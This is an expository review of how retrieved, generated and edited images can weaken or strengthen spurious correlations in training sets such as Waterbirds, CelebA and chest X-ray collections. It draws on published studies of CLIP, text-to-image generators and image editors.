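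CLIP's embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which shape. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings alone to name the colour of a given shape, and it was right 96% of the time, against 12% for guessing. On the text embeddings it was right every time. CLIP loses this information when it compares an image with a text, probably because in most training batches the objects and attributes a caption mentions are enough to identify the right one, however they are paired. The researchers then trained a single matrix to adjust the text embeddings before the comparison, using captions with swapped words as wrong answers.

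| Test (choice of two captions, % correct) | Original CLIP | With adjusted text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 58 | 95 |
| Rendered animals, first set | 53 | 97 |
| Rendered animals, second set | 50 | 94 |
| Real photographs: attributes (ARO) | 63 | 69 |
| Real photographs: relations (ARO) | 63 | 82 |
| Real photographs: swapped words (SugarCrepe) | 62 | 74 |

The adjustment is attractive for retrieval because it doesn't change the image embeddings, so the owner of an image pool doesn't have to process billions of images again. But the gains are much smaller on real photographs than on rendered scenes, and the adjusted model was slightly worse at naming single objects.

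Other work suggests that CLIP adds up the words of a phrase. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) computes heat maps of the image regions that contribute to a CLIP score. Adding the maps for the single words gave the best approximation of the map for the whole phrase, even when one of the words did not fit the picture. CLIP can still respond to combinations of words. When a picture contained three toys, adding a colour to the word "toy" moved the highlight to the toy of that colour.

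For a single bird against a single background, a model that merely adds up matches to each word should still tend to rank a picture with both a waterbird and a forest above a picture with only one of them, so swapped colours are less relevant here. But a strong match on one word can make up for a weak match on the other, because the similarity score doesn't require both conditions to hold. A sharp photograph of a duck on a lake, with a few trees on the far shore, may outscore a photograph of a duck half hidden among ferns. If CLIP has also learned to match "waterbird" to water, the lake raises the first photograph's score further.

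Building a query from separate pieces seems to make retrieval worse. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), descriptions of single objects retrieved fine details almost perfectly, but averaging the embeddings of several objects into one query gave a top-ten recall of 9.4%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary CLIP. Someone who wants waterbirds in forests would probably do better to search for waterbirds and then test each result for a forest than to combine the two in one vector. This still depends on the first search returning some waterbirds that are not on water.

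### Asking for a waterbird without water

CLIP, like image generators, tends to ignore negation, so a query that tries to exclude a spurious feature, such as "a waterbird, no water", may still retrieve images that contain it.

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "there is no car in the image" to captions that CLIP models could otherwise match to their photographs. For three ordinary CLIP models, the right image then appeared among the first five results less often, by about 7 to 8 percentage points. They also built a harder test from 10,000 pairs of generated images, in which only one image in each pair contained a given object. On this test, even a model trained specifically to handle negation scored 18 points lower when the captions contained negations.

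In a separate test, the models had to pick the true statement about a picture from four. On one set of photographs, the original CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true statement described what was present and 3% when it described what was absent. The second score was below the 25% expected from guessing because CLIP often chose a statement that named an object in the picture, even though the statement denied that the object was there. Increasing the model's size from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help, but training on millions of artificial captions with negations raised recall on negated queries by 10%.

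Models that answer questions about images have trouble with negation too. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant limitations in 20 of them, and their performance first fell and then rose as the models got larger. The best current models may therefore be useful for checking a few thousand results, but running one on every image in a pool of billions would take far more compute than comparing a query with stored CLIP embeddings.

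Queries are safer when they describe what should be in the picture, such as "a duck on a forest path". The query "a duck without water" is likely to retrieve the pictures it was meant to exclude, because it contains the word "water".

### What CLIP has already removed from the pool

Caption search uses only text, but CLIP's weaknesses can still affect it because dataset builders often used CLIP to choose which images entered the pool. LAION-2B, for example, includes only image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.28, so a caption search there can find only images that passed this filter.

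Hong and colleagues examined what such a filter removes. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection in the DataComp benchmark, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity, a standard procedure for this benchmark. The filter kept pairs with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" in the caption less often than pairs with other identity words.

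Hong and colleagues ran a commercial face-analysis program on 100,000 images and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. The program classed 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Older women and young boys were already scarce, and the filter kept them less often than men and girls of the same ages. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this removal of a larger share of groups that were already small.

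Filtering also favored English. English accounted for 35.5% of captions in a random sample, and 48% of the English pairs passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. English would therefore make up about 57% of the filtered data. A search for waterbirds in that data would draw more heavily on English-language websites, and perhaps on the birds and landscapes that appear there.

Captions that contained "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also contained a word for a man than a word for a woman, while the reverse was true for "queen" and "girl". This is the finding closest to spurious correlations, because selection that favours familiar combinations over exceptions would strengthen a correlation.

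The audit doesn't prove that CLIP's associations cause all these differences. Some websites have more accurate captions than others, and a filter that selects for accurate captions would favour the people who appear on those sites. The face-analysis program also makes mistakes, which may differ between groups. Whatever the cause, nobody can retrieve images that are missing from the pool.

Repeated filtering can compound the loss. Suppose that 5% of waterbird photographs on the web show land, and that CLIP keeps these at half the rate of the others. This rate is invented, since Hong and colleagues studied people, languages and websites, not birds. The filter that creates the pool reduces the share of these photographs to 2.6%. If Geng and colleagues' final step, which keeps the images most similar to the class name, has the same effect, the share falls to 1.3%. That step compares each image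 only with a prompt such as "a photo of a waterbird", so a forest background does not raise an image's score. Including the background in the prompt would at least favor images with the right scenery, but it would reintroduce CLIP's difficulty with combinations.

### Images that outsiders can change

Anyone who retrieves images from the web relies on captions and files supplied by strangers, some of whom may plant misleading material. Large datasets often consist of web addresses and captions, and the original images may have been replaced by the time a user downloads them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an outsider with $1,000 could have gained control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Even a few dozen planted images in a pool of billions could matter in a targeted search, because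 they could make up a large share of the few hundred results for a rare combination. As a defence, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every image, so that users can reject any file that has changed. For collections that copy websites at regular intervals, they suggest copying pages in random order or leaving time for moderators to undo malicious edits. Checking fingerprints also rejects harmless images, because resizing an image changes its fingerprint. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check also cannot detect an image that was planted before its fingerprint was taken.

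### Source marks, access and leaked test images

The main advantage of retrieval is that real photographs have no generator artefacts, such as blurred edges or impossible engines on an aircraft. This advantage holds only if the pool contains few generated images, which is more likely in collections made before text-to-image models became popular.

Real photographs can still contain signs of their source. Hong and colleagues found that images from stock-photo websites passed the CLIP filter far more often than any other category, and that many of the high-resolution ones had watermarks. If most of the added images of waterbirds on land came from such sites, a classifier could learn to associate watermarks with waterbirds. Retrieving images for all four groups from the same sources would reduce this risk.

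Retrieval also requires a pool that the user can search. Geng and colleagues could compare retrieved with generated images because Stable Diffusion's training data was public. They knew of no other modern text-to-image model for which this was true. LAION-2B had a ready-made index for its images but not for its captions. Computing the caption embeddings took about two hours on 100 graphics processors, and building the index took another 12 hours on 128 processor cores. Access can also end, as it did when LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after an investigation found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. Medical or industrial images may not be in any public pool.

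Finally, a web pool may contain images used to test the classifier. Geng and colleagues removed likely duplicates of their test images before training. They then looked for images from the benchmarks' training sets, which made up 5.6% of the data retrieved for ImageNet (145,370 images) and 3.5% of the data for cars. They found none in the data for textures. Removing these images as well made little difference to their results.

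Such leaks affect measured accuracy more in small groups. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so nine leaked photographs that the classifier would otherwise have got wrong could raise its accuracy on that group by five percentage points. Waterbirds has a further problem because its test images are composites. The pool may contain the original photograph of a bird, and a duplicate check that compares whole images could miss it because the background is different. Anyone testing on Waterbirds should therefore compare retrieved images with the original bird photographs too.

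## Generating new images from prompts

A search can return only photographs that are still in the pool. A text-to-image model can attempt any combination described in a prompt, including those that rarely appear on the web, so someone who needs 900 images of waterbirds on land can try to generate them.

### From a prompt to a labelled image

The easiest way to write prompts for new images is to use a template with one blank for the class and one for the background. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used "photo of a {class} on {background}", which gives four prompts for the four Waterbirds groups. One prompt can produce any number of pictures, and they made 5,000 per group with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The labels come from the prompt, so every picture generated from "a photo of a waterbird in a forest" is labeled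 "waterbird" and "land".

A language model can also write the prompts. In an early example, *TTIDA* (Yin, Kaddour and colleagues, 2023) trained the small language model GPT-2 on photo captions. GPT-2 then expanded the class name "bike" into descriptions such as "a white bike near the wall", which the generator GLIDE turned into pictures labelled "bike". On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, doubling the training set with generated pictures improved accuracy by 2.3% when the prompts were bare class names and by 2.6% when they were descriptions.

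Descriptions written by a language model make the images more varied, but they can bring back the correlation between bird and background. A language model trained on ordinary captions will probably put a duck on a pond. Someone repairing the Waterbirds dataset therefore has to specify the background in the prompt and let the language model vary only other details, such as the weather or the bird's pose.

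### When new images strengthen the correlation

Whether generation helps depends mostly on how often the unwanted feature appears in the new pictures. Suppose a class has n real images, of which a share s show the correlated feature, and someone adds m generated images, of which a share q show it. Then

new share = (ns + mq) / (n + m)

Subtracting the old share s gives the change:

change = m(q − s) / (n + m)

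The new pictures weaken the correlation between waterbirds and water if q, the share of them that contain water, is below s, the share in the original dataset. They strengthen it if q is above s. The toy dataset has 1,000 waterbirds, 95% of them on water, and 900 new waterbird pictures are meant to bring this share down to 50%. It reaches 50% only if none of the new pictures contains water. If 40% of them do, the share falls only to 69%. If 98% do, it rises to 96.4%, and the classifier would have been better without the new pictures.

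A generator has to be very bad to make a skew of 95% worse, but it doesn't have to be very bad to miss the target. The number of pictures needed to reach a target share t is

m = n(s − t) / (t − q)

With q = 0.4, reaching 50% takes 4,500 new pictures instead of 900. As m grows, the share with water approaches q, so if half or more of the new pictures contain water, no number of them will balance the class.

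Errors in the other class matter too. If all 900 landbirds on water come out as intended but 40% of the new waterbirds are on water, a classifier that looks only at the background is right about 59% of the time on the enlarged set, down from 95% on the original. The background is then a weak cue, but still a useful one.

### Backgrounds that follow the bird

When Basu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for waterbirds on land, many of the pictures contained water. They then used "water" as a negative prompt, which steers the picture away from a word at each step of generation, but water still appeared in more than half of the examples they show. These examples illustrate the problem, but a handful of pictures from a 2022 model gives a poor estimate of q.

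Image generators often fail on pairs of objects that usually have different backgrounds, probably because such pairs are rare in the training data. *DOS* (2025) found that these objects appeared together in a large set of captions significantly less often than objects with similar backgrounds, and suggests that this partly explains the failures. Newer models still have related problems. In examples from *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.0 drew an opaque planet for "Glass Saturn" and a round one for "Octagon-shaped Earth".

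A generator can fail by leaving out an unusual part of a prompt or by adding something that usually appears with what was requested. *MMDT* (2025) tests whether a generator can draw two things that rarely occur together, such as an apple and a traffic light, and whether it can draw only one of two things that often do, such as a surfboard and a beach. A useful picture of a waterbird in a forest has to avoid both errors by including the forest and leaving out the water.

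Unrequested objects seem harder to prevent than missing ones. For *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to build a test set of usual and unusual object combinations, with captions that named every object and its position. An automatic detector found 89.5% of the requested kinds of object in the first picture and 95.9% within three attempts. Further checks then removed many scenes with unrequested or duplicate objects, and only 44.6% of the generated scenes entered the final set. The researchers also discarded scenes to keep the usual and unusual sets the same size, so the rejected share isn't purely a failure rate. The figures combine both kinds of scene, so they don't show how much harder the unusual ones were to generate.

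Measures of how well a picture matches its prompt can miss pictures that repeat the correlation they were meant to break. For example, a picture of a duck on a forest pond matches the prompt "a waterbird in a forest", which doesn't mention water, but it still shows a waterbird with water.

### Why "no water" can add water

Adding "no water" to a prompt for a waterbird in a forest may not keep water out of the picture. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, tested eight generators on prompts that mention an object only to exclude it, such as a bathroom with no horse. Three proprietary systems (GPT-Image-1.5, Ideogram v3 and Nano Banana) drew the excluded object in at most 12% of pictures. Five open models, including FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew it in 34% to 64%.

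When the researchers replaced the object's name with a blank, the object appeared in less than 5% of the open models' pictures and at most 9% of the other models' pictures. So the object usually appeared because the prompt mentioned it. Waterbirds are probably a harder case, because a generator is more likely to add an unmentioned pond to a picture of a duck than an unmentioned horse to a picture of a bathroom.

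Huang and colleagues also measured how strongly each word influences the picture as it forms, known as attention, in three open generators. The name of an unwanted object received 83% to 90% as much attention as it did when the prompt asked for that object. Words such as "no" and "hidden" received less attention than ordinary words.

Proprietary systems rewrite prompts with a language model before generating an image, which may explain part of their advantage. Huang and colleagues gave the open models prompts rewritten by two such tools. Ideogram's tool usually deleted the excluded object, and the failure rate fell to 11% or less. Qwen's tool stated that the object was absent, and Qwen-Image's failure rate rose from 64% to 81%. As with search queries, describing what is wanted, such as dry ground and ferns, is safer than naming what to exclude.

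CLIP doesn't reliably detect when a generated picture contains an object the prompt excluded. Pictures containing the excluded object had an average CLIP-based score of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for pictures that correctly left it out, so a filter that kept the highest scores would tend to keep the failures. VQAScore, which uses a model that answers questions about images, gave the correct pictures a higher score (0.85, compared with 0.32 for the failures).

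### Correlations that the prompt doesn't mention

A prompt usually leaves most of the picture open, and the generator fills in the rest from correlations it has learned. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 92 occupations with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. The prompts gave the occupation alone, in a fitting place, or in an unrelated place. Depending on the generator, 97% to 100% of carpenters and 94% to 100% of mechanics were men, while 98% to 100% of dancers were women. Varying the setting changed these rates by at most 8 percentage points. The researchers chose these three occupations to illustrate persistent links with gender, so they are not typical of all 92.

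These values of q are for prompts that don't state the person's gender. Kolli and colleagues found that 99% of generated nurses were women. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 photographs of nurses, 85% of them women, and adds 900 generated images only to have more examples. The share of women would rise to about 92%.

Some correlations in generated images are easy to overlook. For example, bakers appeared in warm colours in 95% to 100% of pictures, so generating male bakers to fix a gender imbalance could teach the classifier to associate warm colours with bakers.

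Kolli and colleagues also report that unrelated settings make the pictures more stereotyped, but this depends on how they combine the occupations. The settings raised their measure of how strongly one value dominates an attribute from 0.452 to 0.499 when they pooled all occupations, but lowered it from 0.724 to 0.694 when they calculated it for each occupation and then averaged. This means the settings made the occupations look more alike without making the pictures within each occupation more uniform on average.

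### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

Several studies have concluded that generators make the correlations in their training data stronger. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, dispute this. They studied 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data was public, and compared the share of women in generated pictures with the share in training images whose captions mentioned the occupation:

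amplification = |generated share − 50| − |training share − 50|

A positive result means the generated pictures are further from an even split. The average was 12.57 percentage points, which looks like strong evidence of exaggeration.

But the captions and the prompts differed in wording. The prompts were short, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", and never stated a gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Captions are also more likely to state a person's gender when it is unusual for the job, and they did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A search for every caption containing "mechanic" therefore includes many women whose pictures the model learned to associate with "female mechanic", not with "mechanic".

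| Training captions and prompts compared (Seshadri and colleagues) | Amplification in points |
|---|---|
| All captions with the occupation, short prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions that state no gender, short prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts, short prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions like the prompts and stating no gender, short prompts | 4.35 |
| All captions with the occupation, the same captions as prompts | 0.68 |

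The amplification in the last row is a lower bound, because many of those captions specify a gender. Among captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points. Most of the apparent amplification therefore comes from the difference in wording, but a small part remains unexplained. The model dates from 2022, and the comparison is hard to repeat for generators whose training data is secret.

For someone building a training set, the share of women in the generated images matters more than its cause. In Seshadri and colleagues' example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the generator's training images but 10% of the engineers it generated from short prompts. Adding the generated images to a collection that is 75% male would raise the male share, whether the generator amplifies the imbalance in its training data or only reproduces the gender ratio of training images whose captions state no gender.

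The explanation suggests a remedy, which is to state the unusual feature in the caption. When a caption gave the gender, the generated picture matched the gender in the training image 98.4% of the time. Backgrounds may be harder to control this way, since a forest can contain a pond.

The next table applies the formula to the toy dataset using these rates, with 900 new pictures added to 1,000 waterbird pictures. None of the rates was measured on bird pictures, so the last column only shows how much the differences between them matter.

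| Prompt | Generators | q | New share (50% intended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the person's gender (Seshadri and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2% | 51% |
| Excludes an object by name (Huang and colleagues) | Three proprietary systems | up to 12% | up to 56% |
| Excludes an object by name (Huang and colleagues) | Five open models | 34–64% | 66–80% |
| Asks for a carpenter, no gender stated (Kolli and colleagues) | Four open models | 97–100% | 96–97% |

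### Wrong birds, wrong details and too little variety

Even a low q doesn't guarantee useful images. A generator prompted with "a landbird on water" may well produce a duck, because most birds in photographs of lakes are waterbirds. The formula counts this mislabelled image as a success, as would any check that tests only for water.

As with retrieval, naming a species should help. An earlier method called FFR uses prompts such as "photo of a flamingo on pavement", but Basu and colleagues point out that writing them requires knowledge of the subject. Specific prompts also don't guarantee good training images. When Basu and colleagues trained a classifier only on FFR's images, its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 45.3%, compared with 65.4% for images generated with their own plain template. The two methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect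 of the prompts.

Small details can matter more to a classifier than to a person glancing at the picture. A bird's feet and bill help show whether it is a waterbird, and if a generator draws them carelessly, a classifier trained on the images may rely on them less. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) gives examples of such errors in recent systems. For a stone monument with an inscription, Hunyuan 3.0 produced unreadable characters, Ideogram 3.0 replaced the dates with an unrelated number, and FLUX.2 put the correct name and dates in the wrong place. Gemini 3 Pro Image rendered the monument correctly, but it lost some credit on a prompt with three houses, where FLUX.2 and Ideogram 3.0 scored perfectly.

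The pictures may also be too similar to one another, particularly with strong guidance. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, adding description-based pictures equal to 20% of the training set improved accuracy by 1.3%, while adding two to five times the original set improved it by at most 3.0%. Accuracy therefore rose much more slowly than the number of generated pictures. This doesn't prove that the pictures lacked variety, because real photographs also bring diminishing returns.

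### Tuning the generator on each group

Instead of relying on words alone, Basu and colleagues showed the generator real images from each group. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three ways:

- **LoRA** trains a small set of extra weights on each group. Every group contributed as many images as the smallest one had, which was 56 for Waterbirds.
- **DreamBooth** teaches the generator to connect a made-up word with the images of a group. The prompt for new pictures is then "photo of a [V] bird", where [V] stands for that word.
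- **Clustered DreamBooth** first sorts each group into clusters of similar images and tunes a separate model on each cluster. Waterbirds had three clusters per group and CelebA had 20.

For each method, they generated 5,000 images per group and kept the 75% with the best CLIP scores. The score combined an image's similarity to the class name with its similarity to the group's real images. They trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images alone, then retrained only its last layer on the real images. They froze the rest of the network to try to keep the real images from bringing the correlation back.

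Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used UTKFace, a set of face photographs. The classifier had to recognise gender, and the researchers selected training images so that most females were adults and most males were children. They also made a severe version of each dataset in which 99.9% of images followed the correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first for the original dataset and then for the severe version.

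| Method (Basu and colleagues) | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7 / 29.0 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 74.3 / 31.0 |
| Group DRO, no generated images | 91.4 / 23.5 | 88.9 / 27.2 | 81.6 / 30.5 |
| Stable Diffusion without tuning | 74.6 / 69.9 | 76.4 / 77.1 | 62.0 / 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 / 61.5 | 82.3 / 73.5 | 68.6 / 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 / 82.4 | 82.1 / 78.8 | 57.9 / 66.9 |
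| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 / 84.2 | 84.1 / 81.8 | 76.0 / 60.5 |

On the original datasets, group DRO beat every form of generation. It needs group labels, but so does tuning a generator on each group. Generation was clearly better on the severe versions, where a set the size of Waterbirds would contain only about five images that go against the correlation. Giving those images more weight, as group DRO does, cannot add variety.

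There were also too few of these images to tune a generator on, so for the severe versions the researchers made waterbirds on land using models tuned on waterbirds on water. They emphasised "land" in the prompt and used "water" as a negative prompt. This worked well for Waterbirds and CelebA but failed on UTKFace, where models tuned on boys had to generate pictures of girls. Some of the resulting images showed boys, and others were grey or did not resemble the dataset.

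Part of the gain from tuning on Waterbirds probably comes from matching the dataset's style rather than from better backgrounds. Waterbirds images are unnatural-looking composites, and a tuned generator learns to imitate that look. Basu and colleagues give the mismatch in style between untuned generated images and Waterbirds as a reason for the low accuracy without tuning. The test images have the same pasted look, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

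Tuning can also make the pictures less varied. With plain DreamBooth, the generated images of girls for UTKFace covered a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds, and the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 57.9%, well below that of standard training. Clustering produced more varied faces and a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%. Generating more pictures made little difference on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy stayed between 87.8% and 89.3% for both DreamBooth methods, whether the researchers generated 5,000 pictures in total or 20,000.

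A generator also learns unwanted features that its examples share. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained one to do so. They took pictures that classifiers assign to a class that isn't there, such as flowers labelled "hummingbird", and tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on six pictures for each of six classes. Four classifiers labelled the new flower pictures "hummingbird" between 60% and 100% of the time. Across all six classes, the average was 93.8% with a training objective designed to preserve the misleading feature, and 69.1% with ordinary DreamBooth. High rates are not surprising, because the researchers had chosen examples that fooled all four classifiers, but the results show that six pictures per class can be enough to pass on a misleading feature.

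### Balanced counts are not enough

Basu and colleagues also trained the classifier on real and generated images together, as in the mixing formula, using pictures from clustered DreamBooth. On CelebA, they combined the images so that every group had the same size, which removes the correlation from the group counts. Worst-group accuracy was 46.7%, slightly below the 47.8% from standard training on the real images alone. Two-stage training, which uses the generated pictures first and then retrains the last layer on real ones, reached 84.1%. On Waterbirds, the balanced mixture reached 79.1%, compared with 88.1% for two-stage training.

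Basu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the real and generated images. Such differences could do harm by creating a source shortcut, for example. However, Zhao and colleagues also balanced CelebA with Stable Diffusion images, trained in a single stage, and reached 86.8%. The two studies used different prompts, generators and training procedures, and neither explains why the results are so far apart. Counting the images in each group is therefore only a first check on a generated training set.

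### When generated images train the next generator

Many generated images end up on the web, where developers may collect them to train new generators. If each generator produces rare combinations slightly less often than they occur in its training data, those combinations can become rarer with each new generator. Researchers call the resulting decline in variety and quality model collapse.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of real waterbird photographs have a land background, and that each generator produces this combination one-fifth less often than it appears in its training images. If every new generator trained only on images from the previous one, the share would fall to 4% in the first generator's images and 1.6% in the fifth's. If half of the training images were always real photographs, the share would still fall, but it would level off at about 3.3%.

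Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of unusual examples depends on how prompts are worded. When prompts resemble the captions a generator was trained on, it roughly reproduces the proportions in its training data. Short prompts that leave out the unusual feature produce fewer images that have it. The same loss can occur within a single project if someone tunes a generator on a training set that already contains generated images, so it is worth recording which images are real.

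## Editing real images to break a correlation

A generator that makes an image of a waterbird in a forest creates both the bird and the trees, and it can get the bird's feet or bill wrong. An editing tool starts from a photograph of a real waterbird and changes the background. If the edit works, the bird keeps its real feet and bill, and the original class label is still correct.

Editing also helps with the shortage of examples. The toy dataset has only 50 waterbirds on land, but an editor can move any of the 950 waterbirds on water into a forest, so the new images can show hundreds of different birds. Each edited image and its original show the same bird with the same label in different places, which helps the classifier learn to ignore the place.

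These advantages all depend on the editor changing the background and nothing else.

### Two ways to edit a photograph

The simpler method, Img2Img, partly covers a photograph with noise and then removes the noise while following a new prompt. A setting called edit strength controls how much noise is added. At a low setting, the result stays close to the original and may still show the lake, while a high setting produces the forest but may also change the bird.

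The other method is InstructPix2Pix, the instruction-following editor that ASPIRE also uses. Its developers trained it on pairs of images, each with the instruction that turns one into the other. Dunlap and colleagues note that most of these pairs show changes of style in artistic pictures, which are unlike photographs from wildlife cameras. When they tried it on such photographs, it often produced an airbrushed look or erased most of the original image. A classifier trained with its edits reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for Img2Img edits. On Waterbirds, however, they used InstructPix2Pix because the Img2Img edits were so poor. Anyone editing a new dataset therefore has to try several editors and look at the results.

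### How ALIA chooses, makes and discards edits

Dunlap and colleagues propose ALIA, a method that captions the training photographs, condenses the captions into a few descriptions of settings, edits the photographs to match these descriptions and discards failed edits. It doesn't matter if a caption names the wrong species, because ALIA uses only the settings. ALIA adds the correct class name to each description before making two edited versions of every photograph.

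CLIP then compares each edited image with "a photo of a bird" and with vague alternatives such as "a photo of geometric shapes". ALIA drops the image if an alternative fits better, and checks the rest with a classifier trained on the original photographs.

The classifier check follows one rule:

discard an edit if the classifier's confidence in the class it predicts ≥ its average confidence in the correct label for training images of that class

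ALIA keeps the edited images that the classifier labels with low confidence. A confident prediction of the original class probably means the edit changed too little to be useful, while a confident prediction of another class probably means the edit damaged the animal.

This rule is reasonable when the classifier recognises the animal, but it can remove useful images when the classifier relies on the background. Suppose the editor moves a waterbird into a forest without altering the bird. A classifier that has learned to detect forests will label it a landbird with high confidence, so ALIA will treat the bird as damaged and discard one of the best counter-examples. This problem is inferred from the rule, and the Waterbirds results suggest that the harm was limited, since the filters slightly improved accuracy, though by less than the variation between runs.

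| Accuracy in % (Dunlap and colleagues) | One hand-written prompt | ALIA's descriptions | ALIA's descriptions and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 79.9 | 82.6 | 84.9 |
| 200 bird species | 71.0 | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| Waterbirds | 63.6 | 70.2 | 71.4 |

In the wildlife test, the classifier had to recognise animals at two camera locations that were missing from its training set. ALIA improved accuracy by about 17 percentage points over training on the original images alone. It also did better than adding about 2,200 real photographs from other new locations. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage over real images is partly because ALIA's descriptions came from photographs of the test locations with no animals in them.

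On the 200 bird species, accuracy rose until Dunlap and colleagues had added 1,000 edited images, 20% of the original training set, and then declined as they added more. Adding images generated from text alone lowered accuracy almost immediately. They suspect that the generated images differ too much from the real ones, so a classifier trained on many of them adapts to generated images rather than real ones.

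### A training set with no exceptions

Dunlap and colleagues made Waterbirds harder by removing the minority groups. Their training set had 874 landbirds, all on land, and 265 waterbirds, all on water. A classifier that used only the background would correctly label every training image and about half of the test images.

With ALIA, class-balanced accuracy was 71.4%, about 7 points higher than with other ways of augmenting the data. Adding real examples of the missing groups worked even better, and Dunlap and colleagues describe their result as much lower than the state of the art. The average also combines two very different accuracies. Half of the test images of each class show the bird in its usual place, so if a classifier got 95% of those right and scored 71.4% overall, it got only 48% of the others right.

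One likely reason is that ALIA varies the backgrounds without targeting the missing combinations of bird and background. Three of its seven descriptions for Waterbirds include water (a lake, a beach, and open water with a city skyline). The researchers added 189 edited waterbirds. If these used the seven descriptions equally and every edit worked, 81 would still have water in the background, and the share of waterbirds with water would fall only from 100% to 76%. Using only the land descriptions for waterbirds would lower it to 58% with the same number of images. Someone would have to identify the correlation first, which ALIA does not require. Dunlap and colleagues suggest adapting ALIA to find and strengthen rare pairings of class and setting.

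Even so, descriptions of specific places were clearly better than the hand-written prompt, which asked only for a bird "in nature". A lake already fits that prompt, so the editing model does not need to replace it with a forest.

### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

ALIA can fail to break a correlation if its prompts describe the wrong backgrounds. Even with the right prompt, the image-editing model can reproduce the correlation because it learned it from its own training data. The clearest example comes from chest X-rays.

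A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, which appears on an X-ray as two thin parallel lines. A small pneumothorax is hard to see, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. In CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays, only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax.

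One way to get more X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax (collapsed lung) is to edit the pneumothorax out of X-rays that show both. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this in *RadEdit* with a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. The model had learned to associate drains with pneumothorax, so when they edited the whole image with the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest X-ray, the drain could disappear too.

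Pérez-García and colleagues wanted images for testing classifiers. If editing removes the drain, a classifier that relies on drains will correctly report no pneumothorax and appear to pass the test.

If an editing tool removes the drain along with the pneumothorax, training on the edited image strengthens the correlation, even though the image has the correct label. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 800 of them showing a drain, and 1,000 without a pneumothorax, 10 of them showing a drain. Someone edits the pneumothorax out of the 800 images with drains and adds the results to the dataset. If the tool keeps every drain, the share of images without a pneumothorax that show a drain rises from 1% to 45%. If it removes 30% of the drains, the share rises to only 32%. If it removes all of them, the share falls to 0.6%, and a drain becomes an even better sign of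 a pneumothorax than before.

### Why editing the whole image fails

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers by editing the whole image. A captioning model describes a test photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption, such as the background, an object or an adjective. The researchers trained that language model on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption, reusing some attention maps from the original to keep the layout similar. LANCE measures how much the classifier's accuracy drops on the edited images. In one example, a classifier recognised a dog sled correctly but was highly sensitive to the breed of the dogs.

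Prabhu and colleagues discard a caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the class name. This protects the class in the caption, but nothing marks which parts of the picture must stay the same, so the image-editing model can change several things even when only one word of the caption has changed.

When Pérez-García and colleagues applied LANCE to X-rays, using prompts they wrote themselves, it sometimes removed the drain. In another image, it kept most of the drain but turned the pneumothorax into something resembling a wire and altered the heart and abdomen. It also erased the small markers that show the left or right side of the body. The researchers give only examples and do not report how often the drain disappeared.

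The RadEdit paper measured a related problem by adding fluid to healthy lungs in X-rays. These edits should have left the outline of the lungs unchanged, so the paper compared the original outline with one traced by a separate model after editing. The overlap between the two is given as a Dice score, where 100 is a perfect match. The score was 95.5 for unedited X-rays, at most 80.1 after whole-image edits, and 93.9 with RadEdit, the paper's own method. Editing the whole image had therefore often moved or reshaped the lungs.

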